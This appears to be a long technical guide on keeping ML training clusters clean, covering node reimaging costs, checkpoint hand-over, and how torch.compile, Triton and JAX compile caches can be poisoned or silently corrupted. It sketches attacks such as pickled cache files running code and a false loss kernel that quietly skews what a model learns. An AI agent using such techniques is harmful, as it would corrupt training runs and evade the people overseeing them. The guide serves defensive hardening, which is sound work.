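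A node that loses power may never run the epilog, so the prolog should also check that the node is clean before each job. Slurm runs the prolog on a node only when the job first launches something there, unless the administrator sets `PrologFlags=Alloc`. If the prolog returns an error, Slurm drains the node and puts the job back in the queue. By default, it also holds the job there until someone releases it, so one dirty node can delay a 500-node run.

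### Images and read-only mounts

The same image name can refer to different contents at different times. Kubernetes can take an image by digest, written as `name@sha256:` followed by the hash, and then accepts only an image that matches. Slurm clusters often keep images as ordinary files on shared storage. On the Austrian cluster, users start from a curated PyTorch image, add their own packages and save the result. When images are stored as files, the launcher has to do the check. It should copy the image to the node's local disk, compute the copy's SHA-256 hash, compare that with the recorded one and start the container from the copy. If it checked the shared file and then started from it, someone could replace the file in between. At 1 GB per second, hashing a 20 GB image takes 20 seconds.

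The same reasoning applies to a shared Python environment. If a run imports packages from a network folder that someone else can update, a process that has already loaded a library keeps the old version, while a process that starts on day 12 gets the new one. Different parts of the same training run may then use different code. A read-only mount on the training node does not help, because the update happens elsewhere. Putting the packages inside the image avoids the problem.

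### Rebooting and reimaging

A reboot ends every process and empties `/dev/shm`, but it does not erase the disks. Reimaging (reinstalling the operating system from a known image) also replaces changed system tools, but it may not erase every disk. In the cluster that *Dalek* (2025) describes, each user's scratch folder remains after a job ends and even after the node is reinstalled. The designers chose this because compiling over the network was slow.

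Cloud providers that rent out whole servers need to clean them more thoroughly between customers. NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* describes a procedure that starts by rebooting the server into a separate image, so the previous customer's system isn't running during the cleanup. The software then erases the drives and cleans up the InfiniBand network that connects the nodes. It also checks the firmware versions and confirms the server's inventory before offering the machine to anyone else. If erasing a drive fails, the server stays out of the pool of available machines.

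Two of the checks in that procedure have limits. The memory check passes if a firmware setting that requests an overwrite at the next restart is on, but it does not inspect the memory itself. Measured boot, which records a hash of each piece of software as the machine starts, can run in a permissive mode, where somebody still has to decide what a mismatch means.

The full procedure between every pair of jobs would be excessive for most clusters inside one organisation. It makes more sense when a server moves from one organisation to another, or after a job that had administrator rights on the host.

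### What reimaging costs

If reimaging a node takes 15 minutes, reimaging 500 nodes with eight GPUs each uses 500 × 8 × 0.25 = 1,000 GPU-hours. That adds about 0.035% to a 30-day run on the same nodes, which uses 4,000 × 720 = 2.88 million GPU-hours, but 25% to a one-hour job, which uses 4,000 GPU-hours. The 15 minutes is an assumption that each cluster should replace with its own measurement.

The number of nodes cancels out, so the relative overhead depends only on the ratio of cleaning time to job length. A 15-minute reimage adds less than 1% to jobs longer than 25 hours. An hour-long reimage adds 0.14% to the 30-day run and doubles the time that a one-hour job occupies its nodes.

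Cost is not a good reason to skip reimaging before a long run. The bigger worry is that some nodes won't come back properly. If each of the 500 nodes has a 99% chance of coming back, five will fail on average, and the chance that all of them return is below 1%. A team should reimage some spare nodes too, and start early enough to replace the failures.

For short jobs, the low-water-mark grades can reduce the time spent reimaging, because a node needs reimaging only when it moves from a less trusted job to a more trusted one. If a node alternates between one-hour jobs at grade 0 and grade 3, it needs 12 reimages for every 24 jobs, which adds 12.5% to the running time. If the scheduler groups the jobs so that the trusted ones run together, one reimage is enough, and the overhead falls to about 1%. This rule protects the trusted jobs from contamination but not from snooping, so a node that has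 handled private data still needs clearing before a less trusted job arrives.

### Handing over checkpoints

The next job needs the checkpoint, so no cleaning procedure can delete it. Instead, the team has to control the checkpoint's format and who can write to it.

PyTorch has traditionally saved checkpoints with pickle, Python's general method for storing objects. Loading a pickle file can run code that its author put there. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function accepts only a limited set of object types by default, but a training script that saves other Python objects may turn this protection off. Huawei, whose training software loads checkpoints through the same function, warns that unauthorised users must not be able to write to the checkpoint directory or its parent directories. Anyone who can write to a parent directory may be able to rename the real checkpoint directory and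 put another in its place.

Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends the safetensors format, which stores arrays of numbers and a short description of them, but no code. Using it for the weights is not enough if the optimiser's state, the position in the dataset or the random-number state still goes into a pickle file. Configuration files can also be unsafe: before version 5.3.0 of Transformers, a malicious `config.json` could make the library download and run code from an attacker's repository, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-42943* (2026). Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, notes that this worked even when the user had set the library not to trust remote code.

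A hand-over that covers these problems could work like this:

1. The run saves its weights and optimiser state as safetensors and everything else as plain JSON, in a directory that only the run's account can write to.
2. A small service with its own account copies each finished checkpoint to a second directory, which the run can read but not change. It records the SHA-256 hash of every file, along with the job's identifier and the image digest, in a log that researchers and training jobs can't edit.
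3. When the run restarts, the launcher copies the files to local disk, checks them against the log and loads only those copies.
4. Evaluation and fine-tuning jobs read from the second directory and write their results somewhere else.

Checking a checkpoint's hashes takes little time because the nodes can split the work. If a 4 TB checkpoint is spread evenly over 500 nodes, each one hashes 8 GB, which takes about eight seconds at 1 GB per second.

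A format that holds no code would close the backdoor alleged in the ByteDance case, provided the configuration files were also safe. It would not stop somebody from changing a colleague's weights, because a file with altered numbers is still valid. The restricted directory and the recorded hashes protect against that, but not against an altered copy of PyTorch, which requires the checked image described above.

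A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since the service recorded it. If the run was already contaminated when it saved the checkpoint, the service will record a bad checkpoint. Anything running under the run's account could also interfere with the file in the short gap between the run writing it and the service copying it. Teams should keep older checkpoints so that they can roll a run back to before the problem began.

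### After the run has started

Cleaning every node on the first day of a long run removes what earlier jobs left behind, but not the new state the run takes in over the following weeks.

Hardware failures can bring uncleaned nodes into a run. Suppose a run uses 500 nodes, and each day one fails and the scheduler replaces it. After 30 days the run has used 530 nodes, and if the team cleaned only the original 500, the other 30 joined with whatever their previous jobs left on them. Even one such node can affect the result. In the usual form of distributed training, the GPUs combine their updates at every step, so an error on one reaches every copy of the model.

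Each restart also reads the environment again. A shared library that was sound on day 1 may have changed by day 15, and the run will load the new version without anybody intending it. People or agents with access to the nodes can also change files, settings or running processes at any time. If there is a 1% chance on any given day that something unintended gets into the run, the chance over 30 days is about 26%, even after a perfect clean-up on day 1.

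Teams can lower the daily chance of contamination by treating every restart and every replacement node as a new job, so that the launcher checks the image and the checkpoint each time and rejects nodes that have not gone through the cleaning procedure. Production nodes should accept no logins by default. If someone has to log in to fix a problem, the cluster can record the session and replace that node afterwards, in the spirit of SLSA's rule on remote influence. Coding agents can work on other nodes with read-only copies of the logs and propose changes through code review.

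Intended changes need a record too. Researchers may lower the learning rate or fix a bug during a run, and a later investigator can't tell a legitimate change from a hostile one unless someone recorded who made each change, when, and from which commit. Comparing a node's files with their recorded hashes during the run can catch some unrecorded changes, but it misses code that exists only in the memory of a running process.

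## Sharing compile caches for torch.compile, Triton and JAX safely

PyTorch keeps its compile cache in `/tmp` by default. If each job has its own `/tmp`, the node deletes the cache along with the folder, and the next job has to compile its code again. On a large run, this can leave every GPU idle for minutes. Teams avoid the wait by moving the cache to storage that outlives the job, but other jobs may then be able to write to it.

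A compile cache holds mostly GPU kernels, which are compiled functions that run on a GPU and are unrelated to the operating system's kernel. Programmers can write them in Triton, a Python-like language. `torch.compile`, PyTorch's built-in compiler, generates Triton code automatically. JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, uses a separate compiler called XLA.

### From a Python function to a cached kernel

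When a program first calls a function marked for `torch.compile`, PyTorch does the following:

1. It traces the Python code and collects the mathematical operations into a graph. If it meets an operation it can't handle, such as saving a file, it ends the graph there, runs the operation normally and starts a new graph afterwards.
2. It hashes the graph, together with everything else that should affect the result, into a cache key.
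3. It looks for a stored result under that key and loads it if there is one.
4. Otherwise it merges operations where it can, generates the kernels and saves the result under the key.

*Introduction to torch.compile and How It Works with vLLM*, by Govedič, Zou and colleagues, describes the tracing and compiling in more detail. The source code of PyTorch 2.6 shows that the cache key covers the graph, the shapes of the inputs, the compiler's settings, the source of any Triton kernels the user wrote, and a hash of PyTorch's own source files. PyTorch also adds the GPU's name and the versions of Triton and CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs.

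Triton keeps its own cache, by default in `~/.triton/cache`. According to Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* (2025), each key is a SHA-256 hash of Triton's version and core files, the kernel's source, the type of GPU, the compiler options and certain environment variables. Each key has a folder containing the finished binary and the intermediate results of compilation.

JAX likewise traces the function into XLA's intermediate code and hashes that code with the version of `jaxlib` (JAX's compiled part), the relevant compiler flags and a description of the devices. By default it saves only programs that took more than a second to compile, according to JAX's *Persistent compilation cache*.

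PyTorch has several caches because compilation has several stages. Ulgen, in *Compile Time Caching in torch.compile*, lists them:

| Cache | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| `FXGraphCache` | Compiled graphs |
| `AOTAutogradCache` | Results that cover the forward and backward passes together |
| `TritonCache` | GPU binaries and Triton's other output |
| `AutotuningCache` | Which of several candidate kernels ran fastest in PyTorch's own benchmark |
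| Profile cache (`PGO-cache`) | Which input sizes vary, so that PyTorch recompiles less often |

The torch.compile caches all write to one folder, which is `/tmp/torchinductor_` followed by the username unless the environment variable `TORCHINDUCTOR_CACHE_DIR` changes it. A team can also share entries across a cluster through a Redis database. *Compile Time Caching Configuration* (Ulgen and Larsen) lists a host and a port as the connection settings but no password, so network rules have to keep untrusted jobs from reaching the server.

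A third way to share is to export the cache. The function `save_cache_artifacts()` packs all these caches into one byte string, and `load_cache_artifacts()` unpacks them on another machine.

All of these caches are input-addressed, so a job can't tell from the key whether the stored kernel is genuine.

### Loading an entry can run code

A false entry in a compile cache can run an attacker's code as well as supply a bad kernel. PyTorch 2.6 stores the compiled graph on disk as a pickle file, which can execute code when loaded, as older checkpoints can. The code runs on the node's CPU with all the permissions of the training job.

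PyTorch names a folder after each cache key, because one graph may have several compiled versions for different input sizes. During a lookup, it opens the files in that folder one by one, unpickling each before checking whether it suits the current inputs. A malicious file can therefore run its code even if PyTorch then rejects it. An attacker can read the keys from the folder names instead of guessing them. GitHub's cache refuses to overwrite an existing entry, but in PyTorch's an attacker can add another file next to the legitimate one.

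PyTorch names each cache file after the SHA-256 hash of its contents but does not check the hash when it reads the file. If a file fails to load, PyTorch logs a warning and moves on, and if it finds no usable file, it recompiles. This is sensible for damaged files, but a hostile file could run its code during unpickling, then fail on purpose and leave only a warning in the log. PyTorch unpickles entries from Redis in the same way. Later versions may have changed these details.

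JAX's developers tell users to treat the cache as trusted, and say that letting someone write to the cache directory is equivalent to letting them run code on your machine. Training teams also use vLLM, a program for running language models, to test their models and generate samples. According to vLLM's *Security*, it loads cache contents "without cryptographic integrity verification", and some of the formats can run arbitrary code. Its developers tell operators to protect the cache directory as carefully as the vLLM installation itself.

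Some instructions for sharing caches don't mention that the receiving machines will run whatever is in the cache. For example, SGLang's *Enabling cache for torch.compile* tells users of that program, which also runs language models, to generate the cache once and copy the folder to their other machines. This works well if the folder comes from a machine they control.

PyTorch 2.14 has a newer way to compile ahead of time, `torch.compiler.precompile`, which returns Python source code and a binary cache that speeds up loading. According to PyTorch's *torch.compiler.precompile*, loading the binary cache fills the compiler's caches. PyTorch's *torch.compiler API reference* (2023), in its July 2026 revision, says that loading the pair executes the Python code and that users should treat both as "trusted, executable input".

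The binary half carries a tag called `code_hash`, and loading fails if the tag doesn't match the Python code. This catches mistakes such as a deployment script that copies the new code but leaves the old cache in place. It doesn't catch an attacker who replaces both halves, because computing the hash requires no secret and the attacker can write the correct value into the tag. An attacker who changes only the kernels may not need to change the tag, since, as documented, it covers the Python code but not the kernels. Detecting tampering requires a hash of both files, stored where the attacker can't write, such as in the run's reviewed configuration.

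Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) gives a milder warning about Triton's cache. It notes that Triton loads a kernel whenever the key matches, without any further check, but calls the potential for outright exploitation "unclear" and mentions denial of service and corruption instead. The warning is milder partly because a Triton entry is mostly GPU code, which can't open files or network connections by itself. But Red Hat also found that Triton's cache directory holds driver stubs, small programs that load the kernels from the CPU side. If Triton also reuses these stubs without checking them, anyone who can replace one can run code on the node, and JAX's warning would apply to Triton too.

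### How one entry reaches every GPU

A distributed training job runs one process per GPU, or per few GPUs, and gives each process a number called its rank. The first time a JAX program runs, every process compiles it, but only rank 0 writes to the cache. On later runs, every process tries to read the cache. JAX therefore recommends a shared filesystem or remote storage, because if the cache were on rank 0's own disk, the other processes would have to compile again at every restart.

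The design avoids a lot of repeated work, but after the next restart a thousand GPUs will run whatever is in a single file. This can go wrong by accident too, because if rank 0 is on a node with a faulty library, every rank will use its output.

Processes other than rank 0 only need to read the cache, so in principle only rank 0's account or machine needs write access. JAX's instructions for Google Cloud, however, tell users to make sure their virtual machines can write to the storage bucket, and warn that several nodes may try to write at once. A team that wants to restrict writing to one machine should test that setup with its own programs first.

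With PyTorch's Redis option, a process that finds an entry in Redis saves a copy on its node's local disk, and later runs on that node use the copy. Deleting a bad entry from Redis therefore doesn't remove it from the nodes that have already used it.

Sharing a cache entry also removes a common way to notice errors, which is to compare the results of GPUs running the same calculation. A GPU with a hardware fault produces different numbers from its neighbours, but GPUs that share a false cache entry all produce the same wrong numbers.

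### What a false kernel could do

Triton has a documented debugging feature that lets developers replace a kernel. If `TRITON_KERNEL_OVERRIDE` is set to 1, Triton looks in another folder for a user's version of the kernel before it computes a cache key, and runs that version instead. The feature is off by default, but anyone who can edit the job's shell profile can turn it on and replace kernels without touching the cache.

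Red Hat's engineers tested the added signature check by overwriting the first 4,096 bytes of a signed kernel file with random data and running the program again. The program stopped with the error "Invalid signature", which shows that the check works. The test doesn't show what ordinary Triton would have done with that file, and random bytes are the easy case because they would probably not run as a kernel anyway.

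The hard case is a working kernel that computes something slightly different from the real one. The rest of this paragraph is inference. The kernel would take the same inputs and return outputs of the right shape, so the program would not crash. It could read and change any GPU memory the process can reach, including the model's weights.

Many wrong calculations would make little difference. If a kernel multiplied all gradients (the values used to adjust the model's weights) by 0.9, the effect under plain gradient descent would be the same as lowering the learning rate by 10%. Most large training runs use some form of the Adam optimiser, which divides each gradient by the typical size of recent ones, so the factor would cancel out almost completely.

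A selective change would matter more. The kernel that computes the loss, the measure of the model's error, receives both the model's predictions and the correct answers. A false version could leave out the error on examples that contain a particular word, and the model would learn little from them. If such examples were rare, the overall loss curve would look normal. Deleting the false entry later would not undo its effect on the weights.

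An attacker who can write to a PyTorch or JAX cache can already run ordinary code on the node, which is easier than building a false kernel. The main advantage of a false kernel is that it leaves less evidence, because it needs no extra process and no change to the source code, the container image or the installed libraries.

There appears to be no public report of anyone poisoning a compile cache, and no published attack that alters a model through one. The closest case is probably ByteDance's, but those claims were about PyTorch's source code and the checkpoints. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety because few people have a reason to look, companies have little reason to publish what happens on their private clusters, and a model that trains slightly worse than expected usually has a more ordinary explanation.

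### Wrong entries without an attacker

Accidental contamination is better documented than deliberate poisoning. The most worrying accidents come from incomplete cache keys, because the cache then returns a valid kernel that was compiled for something else.

JAX's key contains the number and arrangement of the devices, but according to its guide, it currently identifies GPUs only by name. Two nodes with the same GPU model but different driver versions therefore compute the same key. This is usually harmless because drivers are meant to run code compiled for earlier versions. An operator who doesn't want to rely on that can make the `custom_hook` function, which returns an empty string by default, return the driver version and the digest of the container image. JAX includes the returned string in the key.

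A version number can also be too coarse. ZacCranko's JAX commit, *harden cache against jaxlib ver*, refers to a change titled "Harden compilation cache against libtpu version mismatch". `libtpu` is the library JAX uses to compile for Google's AI chips. The title suggests that installations with the same `jaxlib` but different `libtpu` versions could share cache entries, but it doesn't show whether this ever produced a wrong result.

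PyTorch tracks changes to its own code more carefully, by hashing the contents of its source files. Someone who has edited their copy of PyTorch for an experiment will normally get different keys and won't share entries with colleagues. But PyTorch also lets users add custom compiler passes, which rewrite the graph before PyTorch generates kernels, and for these it relies on an identifier that the pass supplies. If a developer changes the pass but forgets to change the identifier, the cache will return kernels from the old version. PyTorch 2.6 does not cache a graph if the pass has no identifier.

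vLLM uses many custom passes. Govedič and colleagues write that its integration with `torch.compile` has led to "weird caching issues", and that vLLM has had to turn the cache off for certain models. They put this down to vLLM's reliance on private parts of PyTorch's interface, which its developers were working to replace.

PyTorch's *Engine Caching* describes a cache for engines compiled by TensorRT, NVIDIA's library for running trained models faster. The key combines the structure of the graph, the shapes and types of the inputs, and the settings that affect the engine. It deliberately omits the model's weights, which saves space by letting several fine-tuned versions of a model share one engine. PyTorch puts the current weights in after loading the engine. If this step failed without an error, an evaluation job could report the score of the wrong model. The three parts of the key also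 don't include the GPU model or the TensorRT version, so a store shared by different kinds of node relies on TensorRT to reject an engine it can't use. The page's sample code for keeping engines in a cloud storage bucket loads whatever the bucket returns.

A cache key that changes unnecessarily only wastes time. When a JAX function calls back into Python, its intermediate code contains a memory address that changes at every run, so JAX doesn't cache the function. Functions that use custom partitioning rules get a new key every time, so the cache fills with entries that nobody will use again.

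Damaged files can also cause problems. PyTorch will usually detect a file that was cut short by a power failure, because it won't unpickle, but it could miss a few altered bytes inside a stored kernel. Comparing the contents with the hash in the file's name would catch such damage with very little computation, but it wouldn't stop an attacker, who can give a malicious file a name that matches its hash.

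CUDA has its own cache for code that the GPU driver compiles at run time. In *Persisting CUDA cache between boots*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether CUDA detects corrupted entries. The person who replied didn't know, and suggested turning the cache off with `CUDA_CACHE_DISABLE` if it was a concern. Until NVIDIA documents the answer, that is the safer choice for anyone who can't tolerate a bad entry.

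Shared `/tmp` folders also cause collisions between users. PyTorch includes the username in the name of its default cache folder, but jobs in containers often all run as `root`, so if the containers mount the node's `/tmp`, they all use `/tmp/torchinductor_root`. TensorRT's default folder, `/tmp/torch_tensorrt_engine_cache`, does not include the username. PyTorch's folder name is also easy to predict, so one user could create another user's folder before that person's first job and fill it with false entries. PyTorch 2.6 would load them because it does not check who owns the files. Giving each job a private `/tmp` prevents all of these problems.

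Caches can also end up where the administrator didn't expect them. SGLang's *[Feature] Unified JIT / Precompilation Cache Directory* (2026), a request on the project's issue tracker, describes at least three separate locations with their own settings. If PyTorch's compiler starts first, it can redirect Triton's cache into its own folder under `/tmp`, so protecting only `~/.triton` would miss it. vLLM redirects Triton's cache too. Listing the files a test job creates is a more reliable way to find the caches than reading the settings.

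### What recompiling costs

The case for sharing caches depends on how much compilation costs. Suppose 1,024 GPUs wait ten minutes for the compiler at each cold start (a start with an empty cache), and each GPU costs $2 an hour. One cold start costs 1,024 × 1/6 hour × $2, or about $341. Compiling would cost about $17,000 over a run with 50 cold starts caused by hardware failures and planned changes.

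The ten minutes, the price and the number of starts are all assumptions, though ten minutes is plausible for a large model. AWS says that compiling a large graph for its Trainium chips sometimes takes more than several minutes, and that without a cache every process repeats the work. Red Hat measured a smaller case in *Skip the JITters* (2026), where a language model with eight billion parameters took 112 seconds to start on a machine with two AMD GPUs, and about 62 seconds with a ready-made cache. Those remaining 62 seconds went to loading the model and other preparation.

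A warm start, with a full cache, still takes time to find and load the entries. If this takes one minute, each warm start costs about $34. A run that keeps its own initially empty cache would then have one cold start and 49 warm ones, costing about $2,000 in total instead of $17,000.

Renting the 1,024 GPUs for 30 days costs about $1.47 million, so recompiling at every start would add a little over 1% to the bill. A team with good reason to distrust its cache can afford to run without one for a while.

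If the cache is on each node's local disk, a single replacement node can delay the run almost as long as a cold start, because the other GPUs have to wait while it compiles. Ten minutes of compiling on one node then costs the same $341 as on all of them. This is a good reason to use a cache that the whole run can read instead of the folder in `/tmp`, even when the nodes keep that folder.

### Three ways to share

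The table applies these numbers to three set-ups and to having no cache. It assumes the open shared cache and the trusted writer's cache already contain everything the run needs when it first starts.

| Set-up | Who can write | Which jobs a bad entry can reach | Compile cost over 50 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cache | Nobody | None | $17,100 |
| Open shared cache | Every job | Every later job that computes the same key | $1,700 |
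| Cache for one run | The run's own account | Later starts of the same run | $2,000 |
| Read-only cache from a trusted writer | One reviewed job | Every job that uses the cache | $1,700 |

The open cache saves about $307 more than a cache kept for one run, which is the difference between one cold start and one warm one. If a spoiled run means losing the $1.47 million, the open cache is worth using only if it raises the chance of spoiling the run by less than about 0.02 percentage points. The per-run cache is the easy choice for a long run, because no one can show that the risk is that small when dozens of researchers and agents can write to the same directory.

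Based on JAX's warning, an open cache is still reasonable if everyone who can write to it may already run code in the accounts that read it. A cache for one person's experiments meets this condition if that person doesn't run strangers' code, but a directory that a whole department can write to does not.

#### A cache for each run

A cache for one run should be in a folder that the launcher creates empty and that only the run's account can open. This script sets it up for the tools described above:

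```bash
set -eu
umask 077
root="/shared/compile-cache/$RUN_NAME"
mkdir -p "$root"
[ "$(stat -c '%u %a' "$root")" = "$(id -u) 700" ] || exit 1

export JAX_COMPILATION_CACHE_DIR="$root/jax"
export TORCHINDUCTOR_CACHE_DIR="$root/inductor"
export TRITON_CACHE_DIR="$root/triton"
export VLLM_CACHE_ROOT="$root/vllm"
unset TRITON_KERNEL_OVERRIDE
```

`RUN_NAME` must stay the same when a run restarts and be new for every new run. The fifth line stops the job if someone else owns the folder or its permissions are too loose. Other users must not be able to rename anything in `/shared/compile-cache`, for the same reason they must not control the parent of a checkpoint directory.

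JAX's compile cache has no way to remove old entries on Google Cloud, so the JAX guide suggests setting the storage bucket to delete each file after the expected length of the run, for instance after ten days. This rule is meant to limit the size of the cache, but it also limits how long a bad entry can last. It keeps runs apart only if each one has its own folder.

Giving each run its own cache doesn't stop a false entry from affecting later starts of that run. If a person or agent with access to a node writes a false entry on day 5, every later start will load it, even on freshly reimaged nodes. Emptying the cache costs about $307 each time, so the team can afford to do it after every change to the code or the image, and after anyone logs in to a production node.

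#### A read-only cache

A trusted writer adds little to this for one long run. It makes more sense for a team that runs many short jobs on the same code. A ten-minute compile lengthens a one-hour job by a sixth, and compiling would cost about $4,300 across 200 such jobs on 64 GPUs each.

Filling the cache can be cheap because JAX can imitate a cluster on one machine. With `jax_mock_gpu_topology` set to `128x8x1`, a process compiles as if it were in a job with 128 nodes, eight processes per node and one GPU per process. The machine must have the same model of GPU as the cluster, and the process must have as many GPUs as it would in the real job. Ten minutes on an eight-GPU node costs $2.67. The run's numerical results are probably wrong because the rest of the cluster isn't there to exchange data with, so the job should discard them and keep only the cache.

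For PyTorch, the exported artifacts are convenient because a team can hash them as a single file. The procedure resembles the hand-over of a checkpoint:

1. After a reviewed change to the training code, a job with its own account starts from an empty cache, runs the model once and calls `save_cache_artifacts()`. If different ranks run different parts of the model, it has to do this for each part.
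2. The job records the file's SHA-256 hash, the commit and the digest of the container image in a place that training jobs can't edit.
3. The launcher on each node copies the file to local disk, checks the hash and stops if it is wrong. It must do this before anything calls `load_cache_artifacts()`.
4. The training job loads the file into a private folder, where it can also save any kernels that the trusted job didn't compile.

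The private folder in the last step is easier to manage than a read-only mount. When PyTorch 2.6 finds a compiled graph, it may also have to write the graph's Triton kernels into Triton's cache, which a read-only mount would prevent. According to Ulgen, PyTorch checks that the artifacts came from the same PyTorch and Triton versions and the same GPU. This check catches a file meant for another cluster, but not a forged file made for this cluster.

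Red Hat has built two tools for the same purpose, which it describes as works in progress, not supported products. Its Model Cache Vault packs a Triton or vLLM cache into a container image, which a team can sign with Cosign. A node verifies the signature, extracts the cache and starts the model, which is how Red Hat got the 62-second start. Nothing checks the files again after extraction, so they too belong in a private folder. Cosign's default method permanently records the signature, and possibly the signer's email address, in a public log. A team that wants to keep its work private can use its own key and log instead.

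The other tool signs each kernel and checks the signature when Triton looks up the kernel. This protects against changes during a long run, but only where a program uses Triton directly. Red Hat explains that PyTorch and vLLM keep their own copies of compiled kernels and load them without Triton's lookup, so the check happens at most once. The tool can also fall back to the ordinary compiler if the signed cache lacks a kernel. Triton then saves the new kernel in its normal, unsigned cache, which still needs protection.

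Whatever tool it uses, the trusted writer should compile everything from reviewed source code and refuse compiled files from anyone else. Hugging Face's *Security* tells people who publish GPU kernels on its platform never to merge a pull request that contains a `build/` directory, because the binaries in it may be compromised and a reviewer can't detect this by reading them.

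## Checking that a cached result matches a clean one

Restricting who can write to a cache makes a false entry less likely, but it doesn't verify the entries already there. SLSA requires identical output with or without the cache, which suggests building both ways and comparing the results. This works for software whose build produces the same bytes every time. GPU kernels can fail the comparison when nothing is wrong, so training teams need other checks, each of which misses some errors.

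### Three builds

If a maintainer compares one cached build with one clean build and they differ, the cause may be the cache or the build itself. A second clean build helps to tell which. For the JavaScript package, the procedure is short:

1. Run the release build with the cache as usual, but don't publish yet. Record the SHA-256 hash of the package file.
2. Start a new machine from the same image digest, check out the same commit, turn the cache off and build again.
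3. Repeat the clean build on another new machine.
4. Compare the three hashes.

If the two clean builds differ, the build is not reproducible, and the maintainer has to fix that before the comparison means much. If they match and the cached build differs, something from the cache probably changed the package. The maintainer should keep the cache entry and the logs, and hold the release until somebody has explained the difference. A program called diffoscope helps with this. It unpacks both files, including archives inside archives, and shows which parts differ:

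```bash
sha256sum cached/package.tgz clean-a/package.tgz clean-b/package.tgz
diffoscope clean-a/package.tgz cached/package.tgz
```

Every difference between the cached and clean results deserves an explanation, even if it looks trivial. If a team leaves a file out of the comparison because it usually contains a timestamp, it will also miss a malicious line in that file. Removing the timestamp from the build is safer than skipping the file.

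A project that waits for a clean build before releasing loses the time the cache saved, so it might as well release the clean build. It can instead publish the cached build and compare the two afterwards. That can't prevent a bad release, but it limits how long one goes unnoticed.

Matching packages don't rule out an attack like the one on TanStack, where code from the cache uploaded its own packages. To catch such an attack, a maintainer has to compare the restored files with a fresh download from the same lock file before running any of the restored files.

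### How many builds are reproducible

Some Linux distributions have worked on reproducibility for years. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) reports that in November 2023, 95.2% of the packages in Debian's Bookworm release for 64-bit PCs were reproducible, compared with 75.8% of Arch Linux's. Neither distribution required its packages to be reproducible, but Bitcoin Core and Tor Browser test each release for reproducibility before publishing it.

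*Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) rebuilt old versions of Nix packages, compared them bit for bit with the original results, and concluded that reproducibility is achievable at scale. According to *No Snake Oil* (2026), which reviews this research, the study covered more than 700,000 packages and found high but not perfect reproducibility, with build dates stored in the output causing a significant share of the failures. Python packages on PyPI reproduce much less often, mainly because of timestamps inside the archives. The packages that do reproduce mostly use build tools that set those timestamps to a fixed value.

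A maintainer can often make progress toward matching results by keeping the dates in them constant. Many tools read an environment variable called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` and use its value instead of the current time.

The comparison gets harder as a release ages. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) rebuilt 18,904 old versions of Android apps that had passed a reproducibility test between September 2018 and February 2026. The overall share of reproducible apps had risen, but old versions became harder to rebuild as the build environments changed. A team should run the comparison at release time and keep the machine image in case it needs to repeat the comparison.

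### Why two clean kernels can differ

A kernel can fail the comparison because the compiler chooses between different versions of it. Triton's autotuner compiles a kernel in several configurations, which divide the work among the GPU's threads differently, times each one and keeps the fastest. If two configurations run at almost the same speed, small variations in timing can change which one it keeps, even between two clean machines. A job that reuses a cached choice can therefore run another version than a job that repeats the timing.

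The configurations do the same mathematics but don't always give the same bits, because a computer rounds after each addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1000 at every step, since 1004 rounds to 1000. If one thread adds the first pair and another adds the second, they get 1000 and 8, and the total of 1008 rounds to 1010. GPUs keep more digits, but their sums can also depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) added eight numbers that cancel to zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers.

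Thinking Machines Lab points out that a single GPU repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives the same bits each time. With a fixed configuration, most kernels give identical results on every run. The exceptions, which include some kernels used in the backward pass of training, let threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

How much the configuration affects the output depends on the kernel. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared 20 configurations of a sum generated by `torch.compile`, and no two gave the same bytes. For one matrix multiplication, all 6,304 configurations agreed. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found the same variation between kernels for serving language models. They add that the source code doesn't show which configurations agree, so this has to be measured.

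A PyTorch developer has shown that timing alone can change a model's output. According to a commit message that SemanticDiff reproduces, the developer deliberately distorted the compiler's benchmark results, which changed the outputs of two models but not a third. Nobody had tampered with a kernel, so a difference between a cached run and a clean one is poor evidence of poisoning unless both used the same configurations.

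### Fix the compiler's choice

The remedy is to save the autotuner's choices once and give them to every job, including the clean one. XLA can write them to a text file:

```bash
# Once, on a trusted machine
XLA_FLAGS="--xla_gpu_dump_autotune_results_to=tuning.textproto" python train.py

# On every machine that trains or checks
XLA_FLAGS="--xla_gpu_load_autotune_results_from=tuning.textproto" python train.py
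```

The file of tuning results belongs in the reviewed source repository, because a clean machine that read its tuning choices from the suspect cache would no longer be clean. According to OpenXLA's *Persisted autotuning (GPU only)*, the file works well only on the type of GPU that produced it. If the model changes, XLA tunes any new kernels from scratch, so the team has to regenerate the file. OpenXLA also doesn't guarantee that the file works with XLA's other store of tuning results, a folder that JAX turns on by default with its compile cache. Setting `jax_persistent_cache_enable_xla_caches` to `none` avoids that conflict.

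According to PyTorch's documentation, the setting `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms` instead stops the compiler from choosing kernels by timing them where the choice would affect the numbers. For reductions, which combine many numbers into one, the compiler picks a configuration by fixed rules. For matrix multiplications, it uses PyTorch's ordinary kernel, even if a tuned one would be faster. With the option `warn_only=True`, however, the fast attention kernels print a warning and then run their non-deterministic code anyway, according to PyTorch.

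A narrower fix may be enough. drisspg (2025), a developer, traced differences in gradients between runs to autotuning over reduction configurations. After he forced a single configuration and applied a related bug fix, repeated runs gave identical checksums.

A test should confirm that the program used the saved choices. For example, AMD's *Offline autotune configs* says that its FlyDSL tool ignores a missing or mismatched config file and continues with its normal lookup, so a job can silently run without the saved choices.

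Fixing the autotuner's choice of kernel makes two compilations comparable, but doesn't detect anything by itself. It can also reduce speed. Yang and colleagues try to recover some of that speed by letting the autotuner choose only among kernels that give the same bits. Their checker reads the compiled assembly, works out the order in which each kernel adds its numbers, and accepts two kernels as equal only if the orders match. Across 51,152 configurations, it never accepted a pair that gave different results. But it is often too strict. For one kernel, it sorted the configurations into 138 groups when there were really six.

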